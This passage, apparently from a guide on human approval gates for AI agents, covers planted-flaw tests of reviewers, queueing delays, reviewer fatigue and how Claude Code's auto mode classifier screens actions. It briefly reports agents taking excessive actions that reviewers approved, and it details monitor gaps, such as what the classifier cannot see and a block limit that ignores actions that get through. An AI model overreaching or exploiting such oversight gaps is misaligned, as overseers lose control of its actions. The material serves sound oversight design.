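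Mitchell and colleagues propose a question that suits the final step: "what assumption does this approval rest on?" A reviewer who can't name one probably hasn't understood the plan well enough to approve it. The whole procedure is excessive for a routine, reversible change but reasonable before deleting customer accounts.

### Planting flaws to measure a gate

The most direct way to find out whether reviewers catch flawed plans is to plant known errors in an agent's output and record whether the reviewer notices, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. They cite research on airport security, where software inserts images of dangerous objects into X-rays of passengers' bags.

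*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) describes a similar exercise. An investigator deliberately makes an AI system perform worse, either by editing its answers or by instructing it to make a mistake. Users pass the drill if they reject the bad answer. The paper limits drills to problems that users would have solved better without the AI, so a failure is a sign that they rely on it too much.

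A gate needs a wider test. If the reviewer had no way of knowing about a danger, missing it doesn't show carelessness, but the gate has still failed. It may need a different reviewer or better evidence. The planted flaws should therefore include some that are visible in the request and others that require outside knowledge. For account deletions, they might look like this:

| Planted flaw | How a reviewer could find it |
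|---|---|
| The list contains staff accounts, which the plan excludes | Compare the list with the plan |
| The agent tests the backup only after deleting the accounts | Read the phases in order |
| The retention policy requires 36 months without a login, not 24 | Open the policy |
| Deleting an account cancels the customer's warranty | Know about warranties, or ask what else depends on an account |

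Past mistakes are the best models for planted flaws. The company in this example has had three serious errors in its last 60 bulk deletions and could recreate each one with different names and numbers. A colleague who won't review the test request should confirm that each flaw is serious and that the rest of the request is sound. Otherwise a reviewer might stop the request for a good reason unrelated to the planted flaw.

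The team should use copies of finished requests as tests and mix them with ordinary requests at unpredictable times, including late in the day. Each test request must look real, but approving it must never lead to an action. In the deletion example, the program that deletes accounts could keep a list of the test requests' digests and skip any request whose digest is on the list.

The team should count separately the flawed test requests that reviewers stop for a reason unrelated to the flaw. Someone who sends back the plan with the staff accounts because its summary is too long has prevented the harm but hasn't caught the flaw, and might have approved it if the summary had been shorter. The team should also count how many sound requests the reviewers refuse, since someone who refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

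### How much a perfect score proves

Five planted flaws are too few to show that a reviewer catches every flaw. A reviewer who catches three-quarters of flaws would still catch all five almost a quarter of the time.

To find the lowest catch rate that the result reasonably supports, suppose that the reviewer catches each flaw with probability r. If the tests are independent, the chance of catching all n flaws is r multiplied by itself n times. The usual standard is to rule out any value of r that would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time. The limit is therefore the value for which

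r^n = 0.05, so r = 0.05^(1/n)

If reviewers catch the flawed plans in every test, the one-sided 95% lower bound on their detection rate is 0.549 for five tests and 0.861 for 20. A related calculation gives the bound when they miss some.

| Planted flaws caught | Catch rate that the result supports |
|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | At least about 34% |
| 5 of 5 | At least about 55% |
| 10 of 10 | At least about 74% |
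| 18 of 20 | At least about 72% |
| 20 of 20 | At least about 86% |
| 59 of 59 | At least about 95% |

The number of tests a team needs depends on what it wants to know. The review of the original deletion plan pays for itself if the reviewer catches more than 0.5% of serious errors. If the reviewer catches one planted flaw in one test, that supports a catch rate of at least 5%, ten times the rate needed. But a company that relies on the gate as its main protection needs to know how much harm will get past it. With a 5% chance of a $120,000 loss, a catch rate of 55% would leave an average loss of $2,700 per plan, while a rate of 86% would leave $840.

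The bound applies only to flaws like those in the test. If reviewers catch all ten visible flaws but only three of ten that require outside knowledge, the combined score of 13 out of 20 hides the more important result. Pooling scores across people can also hide a weak reviewer. Giving five people four tests each provides a reasonable estimate for the group but very little information about any one of them.

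### Why approval rates and reading times mislead

Approval software can record approval rates and reading times automatically, so they are easier to collect than the results of planted tests, but neither shows whether the reviewer made the right decision. If 50 of 1,000 requests have a serious flaw, a reviewer who refuses exactly those 50 has the same approval rate as one who refuses 50 at random and stops only two or three of the flawed ones.

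Changes over time are also ambiguous. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for a fall in how often a reviewer disagrees with the agent, which could be a sign of fatigue, but the same fall would occur if the agent's plans got better. They also suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the plans become more complicated. However, reviewers may read faster because they have more experience, and the recorded time will be too long if a reviewer leaves a plan open while away.

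Both measures become less reliable once reviewers know that a manager is judging them by the numbers. If the company expects ten minutes per plan, reviewers can leave the window open for ten minutes. If it expects some refusals, they can refuse a few harmless requests. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers may reuse the data to evaluate staff.

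These measures still help in deciding where to look. If someone approves a 40-page migration plan in 20 seconds, it is worth asking how they decided. A sudden drop in reading time could be a reason to run a few planted tests. Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether reviewers ask for more evidence when the stakes are higher. This comes closer to measuring the review itself, though a reviewer can open a document without reading it.

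### What planted tests cost

Planted tests take up reviewers' time and attention, which the team is trying to protect. In the Waypoint study, people spent an average of 18 minutes reviewing and revising a detailed plan. At that rate, 20 tests would take six hours, plus the time to prepare them.

A small team may also need a long time to collect enough results. If it handles ten high-risk requests a month and adds one test each month, 20 tests will take 20 months, and by then the agent and the reviewers may have changed. Adding more tests gives an answer sooner, but it also makes flaws more common than in ordinary work, so the measured catch rate will probably be too high. Teams that do similar work could combine their results instead.

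The tests may also affect trust in the agent. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 577 people in which 10%, 30% or 50% of an AI's output contained errors. Those who saw more errors used the AI less. The effect on a reviewer could be small, because the task was producing diagrams and the errors were much more common than planted flaws should be. To limit the effect, the team can reveal each planted flaw soon after the decision and leave it out of the agent's record. Otherwise reviewers may start refusing sound plans because of mistakes the agent never made. Some loss of trust would be welcome, though, if the reviewers had trusted the agent too much.

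Secret tests can also damage trust between reviewers and managers. Reviewers should know that tests take place and how the results will be used, but not when the tests will happen. If a missed flaw can count against someone's pay, they have a strong incentive to reject anything doubtful and to hide uncertainty. It is better to use the results mainly to improve the gate. When several people miss the same flaw, the problem is most likely in the approval request. For instance, if nobody notices the cancelled warranties, the dry run should list them.

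## Limiting delay and reviewer fatigue

An approval gate makes the agent wait and takes up the reviewer's working time. Each request also uses up some of the attention the reviewer needs for the next one.

The agent's wait is often the smallest cost of a review. If the account deletion starts a day late, the company pays for one more day of storage. Delay matters more when a customer needs the result or when the facts behind the request will soon be out of date. The reviewer's time is easy to price, at $30 per review in the example. Lost attention is harder to measure, but it can cost the most. Without a gate, errors in such plans would cost an average of $6,000 per plan. If too many minor requests lower the reviewer's catch rate from 50% to 40%, the average loss rises by $600 per plan, which is 20 times the price of the review.

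Attention is already scarce at Anthropic, which uses its own agents heavily. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. They call human attention "the bottleneck for agent output". Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Few companies use agents this much, but any company that adds agents faster than reviewers is heading for the same problem.

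### How long a request waits

A simple formula from queueing theory shows how quickly delays grow. If one reviewer can handle μ requests an hour and λ requests arrive each hour, the average time from request to decision, in hours, is

T = 1 / (μ − λ)

To see why, suppose that on average L requests are ahead of a new one, including the one the reviewer is reading. Each takes 1/μ hours to review, as does the new one, so T = (L + 1)/μ. While a typical request is waiting or under review, λT more arrive, so L must also equal λT. Substituting λT for L and solving for T gives the formula.

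It rests on four assumptions:

- One reviewer takes requests in order of arrival and does nothing else.
- Requests arrive at random, independently of each other, at a steady average rate.
- Review times vary in a particular way (an exponential distribution), with many short reviews and a few long ones.
- Requests arrive more slowly than the reviewer can handle them, and nobody withdraws one.

For a reviewer who can handle ten requests an hour, the averages are:

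| Requests an hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Time from request to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes |
| 6 | 60% | 15 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours |

In every row, the review itself takes six minutes on average, and the rest of the delay is waiting. At ten requests an hour or more, the queue keeps growing. If every review took exactly six minutes, the average delay at nine requests an hour would be 33 minutes instead of an hour. In practice, waits are longer because reviewers also have meetings and several agents may finish at once.

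Adding a gate slows down the existing ones if the same person reviews them all. Suppose agents start three tasks an hour. With one gate per task, the reviewer receives three requests an hour, and each takes about nine minutes from submission to decision. With two gates, each request takes 15 minutes, so a task spends half an hour at gates. With three, each request takes an hour, four times as long as with two, and a task spends three hours at gates.

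Returned requests have the same effect. If agents send six new requests an hour and the reviewer returns a third of all submissions, revised versions raise the total to nine an hour. Each review then takes an hour from request to decision instead of 15 minutes, and the average request needs one and a half reviews.

A busy reviewer can shorten the queue by reading less. At nine requests an hour, cutting the average review from six minutes to five reduces the time to a decision from an hour to 20 minutes. Everyone notices the shorter queue, but an error missed through faster reading may not be discovered for months. Adding a second reviewer to the same queue would reduce the time to about seven and a half minutes while keeping reviews at six minutes, but the second reviewer needs the same knowledge and authority as the first.

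### Whether heavy approval prevents failures

Delay is harder to accept because it does not reliably improve safety. The best-known evidence comes from ordinary software development. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme now run by Google, surveys people who build and operate software. Its 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report found that organisations where an outside manager or committee had to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely as others to be in the lowest group for software delivery performance. DORA found no evidence that more formal outside approval was associated with a lower rate of failed changes.

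The survey can't show that approval caused the slow delivery, because organisations may add approvals in response to past failures. Still, the finding makes sense when the approver is far from the work. A committee that sees only a summary of a change is unlikely to find a fault in it. Slow approval can also lead teams to release changes in larger batches, which are harder to check.

The finding applies only partly to agents, because DORA's measure counts failed changes, and a team can reverse most software changes within minutes or hours. A gate that stopped one disastrous deletion every few years would hardly affect a failure rate, but could easily be worth the delay and effort it adds. DORA also recommends review by colleagues during development, supported by automated tests, so the finding does not count against human review in general. It is a good reason not to send every change an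 agent makes to a committee outside the team, but it gives little support for removing the gate before an irreversible deletion.

### Why attention wears down

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) measured brain activity and eye movements over a five-day working week and found that people paid less and less attention to warnings they had seen before. Attention partly recovered overnight, and it fell more slowly when the warnings changed in appearance. Similarly, Ancker and colleagues (2017) reported that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder from their software with each additional one they received during a patient's visit.

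People also miss things more often when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. The images were no harder in the second case, but people had learned not to expect a tool.

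Long monitoring adds to the problem. In a 1948 experiment, Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it made a double jump. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour.

Reading a plan takes more thought than watching a clock, so these numbers don't apply directly to plan review. They do suggest that different causes need different remedies. Rest may help someone who has been watching for hours, but it doesn't change how rarely dangerous plans appear.

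The closest evidence from agents' work concerns pull requests, which are proposals to add code to a project. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents, 11,429 reviews in all. They sorted each person's reviews by date and compared the earliest tenth with the latest:

| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
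|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The median time from pull request to review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half. People also wrote fewer comments, so the increase more likely reflects a longer queue than slower reading.

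Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. Approval of the agents' code rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the calendar date, and approval of code written by people fell in the same projects. But they didn't measure whether the agents' code improved, and the companies behind the agents updated them during the study. Better code would also attract fewer comments, so the study is consistent with reviewers growing more careless but can't establish that they did.

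Some software practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said they too became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that developers look less closely as requests accumulate in a session, which would fit the falling catch rate in Anthropic's test. They also hypothesize that people who watch an agent and interrupt it when needed pay less attention to its approval requests. They leave both hypotheses for future studies to test, but if the second is right, a team can't simply ask one person to do both jobs.

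### How overseeing agents may weaken the overseer

Rest won't restore a skill that a reviewer has stopped using. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who supervise agents gradually lose the knowledge and critical habits that supervision requires. In their words, "Oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. For example, a database manager who spends two years approving an agent's deletions may forget which tables depend on a customer account.

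They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, tired reviewers will reward confident plans that are easy to skim. The agents then produce more such plans, and reviewers have even less reason to read closely.

The argument is plausible, but it comes from a position paper that reports no experiments. Much of its support comes from other kinds of automation and from studies of people who write or learn with AI. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns documents for someone to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often while a long plan is already under way. They give a reason why adapting may be harder, but they don't show that people will fail to adapt.

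Their remedies have very different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Remedy | What it could mean for account deletions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The reviewer writes down the worst outcome before opening the plan | Experiments on other decisions, with mixed results |
| Breaks and shifts | Nobody reviews plans for hours without a rest | Attention to security warnings partly recovers overnight |
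| Rotation | Two managers take turns reviewing deletions and preparing them | Mitchell and colleagues and Yu and colleagues recommend it, but neither tested it |
| Practice | Once a month, the manager plans a deletion without the agent | Mitchell and colleagues recommend it but did not test it |

Friction also lengthens the queue. If a reviewer who receives nine requests an hour spends seven minutes on each instead of six, requests arrive faster than the reviewer can handle them. A team should therefore add friction only to the few requests where an error would do lasting harm. Rotation also has a drawback, because a newcomer may bring a fresh view of a plan but not know that customer accounts can hold prepaid credit.

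Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to stop rewarding reviewers for volume. This proposal hasn't been tested either, but it would take little to adopt, and a reviewer with a daily quota has an obvious reason to read less.

### How auto mode decides without a person

The surest way to protect attention is to ask for it less often. Claude Code's auto mode does this by having software make most of the decisions about single actions. As Anthropic described it when the feature was new, an action goes through up to four steps:

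1. If the action only reads or searches files, or if the user has written a narrow rule allowing it, it goes ahead. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review and reverse them later.
2. Everything else, including shell commands and requests to websites, goes to a classifier. The classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.
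4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block.

In Anthropic's tests, adding the second look to the quick answer cut the share of ordinary actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the share of overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and hostile text on a web page can't reach it directly. But the classifier also lacks useful facts. If a dry run has just found 600 accounts with prepaid credit, the classifier won't have that result when it evaluates the deletion command.

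Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running unattended, Claude Code ends the process instead. The limit stops an agent that keeps trying to do something the classifier blocks. But it counts only blocked actions, so an agent whose one dangerous command gets through never triggers it. A very long session could also reach the limit through false alarms alone, since a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would produce about 20 in 5,000 ordinary actions.

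When control returns to a person, they may have been away for hours. They will probably be less tired of prompts than someone who has answered 50, but they will know less about what the agent has been doing. The first manual request should therefore include the recently blocked actions and the reasons for blocking them.

Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as it did under the previous default, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a customer story published by Anthropic. Some users in the story still keep certain decisions for themselves. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks each action by hand when a session affects production systems. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

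### Other ways to lower the load

Some decisions can be made once, before the work begins. A team might always allow queries on a copy of the database and never allow deletions outside an approved list. Such rules save attention only if nobody has to decide again about the actions they cover. In Yan's experiment, people who set standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but mostly because some actions fell outside the rules and ran automatically. These people did not reliably save time after counting the time spent setting the rules, and they stopped less of the agent's overreach. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, 133 had a person's approval and 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

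The opposite danger is a limit so wide that it hardly restricts anything. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that "always allow" choices silently widen what an agent can do. A correctly configured sandbox, which confines the agent to an isolated part of the computer, avoids this problem. People should write permission rules before the work starts, when they aren't trying to get rid of a prompt.

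Grouping related requests saves the reviewer from recalling the same background several times. The 400 accounts in the first deletion all involve the same question, so one decision can cover them. However, early requests have to wait for the rest of the group. With six requests an hour and groups of six, the average request waits 25 minutes before the reviewer receives it. The reviewer can also miss a bad item among good ones. The request should therefore group only items that meet the same conditions and list exceptions separately, such as an account with an open complaint.

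Agents can also do useful work while they wait. After sending the deletion plan for review, the agent could run the trial on a copy or prepare the comparison of total credit that finance will need. Some of this work will be wasted. If reviewers send back 39% of plans, as Claude Code's users do, about two in five early starts will be on a plan that has to change. Reviewers may also find it harder to refuse a plan the more work the agent has finished. A team can reduce this effect by hiding the early work from the reviewer, unless it reveals a fact that affects the decision. In that case the agent must withdraw the request and send a new one.

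People can often review a change afterwards if they can undo it. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents save checkpoints for other actions as well as for code, so that developers don't have to catch every problem in advance. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck that he left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. The agent didn't have to wait for him, and he could still reject the code.

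Reviewing changes after they are made gives up the chance to prevent harm, and it helps only if someone does the review. Reviewing a random sample reduces the work but finds rare errors slowly. If 2% of changes contain an error, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one faulty change. A sample may be enough for corrections to product descriptions, but not for deletions from a database whose backup expires in 30 days.

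### What happens when nobody answers

A request can stall even in a short queue if the reviewer is on holiday, so every request needs a deadline, a substitute reviewer and a rule for what happens if neither person responds. The deadline should depend on how long the information in the request will stay accurate and how much harm a delay would do. The substitute needs the same authority and relevant knowledge, and should receive the same request. If the first reviewer has already refused, the agent must not send the request to the substitute.

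For an irreversible step, silence has to mean no. The alternative, in which a request counts as approved once its deadline passes, fails when the reviewer is busiest. Under the assumptions of the queue formula, the share of requests still undecided after t hours is

e^(−(μ − λ)t)

With ten reviews an hour and six requests, about 2% of requests would still be undecided after an hour. With nine requests, it would be 37%. A one-hour deadline with automatic approval would therefore let through more than a third of requests before anyone had decided on them. (The real share would be somewhat lower if expired requests left the queue.)

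Refusal is not always harmless, as with the half-finished database move that leaves customers unable to log in. The plan should name a safe state for the agent to return to, and the reviewer should approve that state along with the plan. For the deletion, the rules could be:

| Step | Who gets the request if the reviewer is silent | If nobody answers by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Trial on a copy | Nobody | The agent runs the trial and reports the result |
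| Deletion of the first 400 accounts | A second database manager, after two hours | The agent deletes nothing and prepares a new request with fresh data |
| Deletion of the other 39,000 | A second database manager, after one day | The agent deletes nothing and prepares a new request with fresh data |
| Expiry of the backup | The head of the database team, three days before the date | The company keeps the backup for another 30 days |

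The last row is easy to get wrong because the backup expires on schedule if nobody decides, and that can't be undone. The team therefore has to set up the extension in advance and confirm that its data retention policy allows it.

The team should count the requests that expire. One or two may mean that a reviewer was ill. If requests expire every week, the team has more gates than its reviewers can handle, and a longer deadline would only let the queue grow. The team needs either another reviewer or fewer requests, and it can start by dropping requests for steps that are easy to undo.
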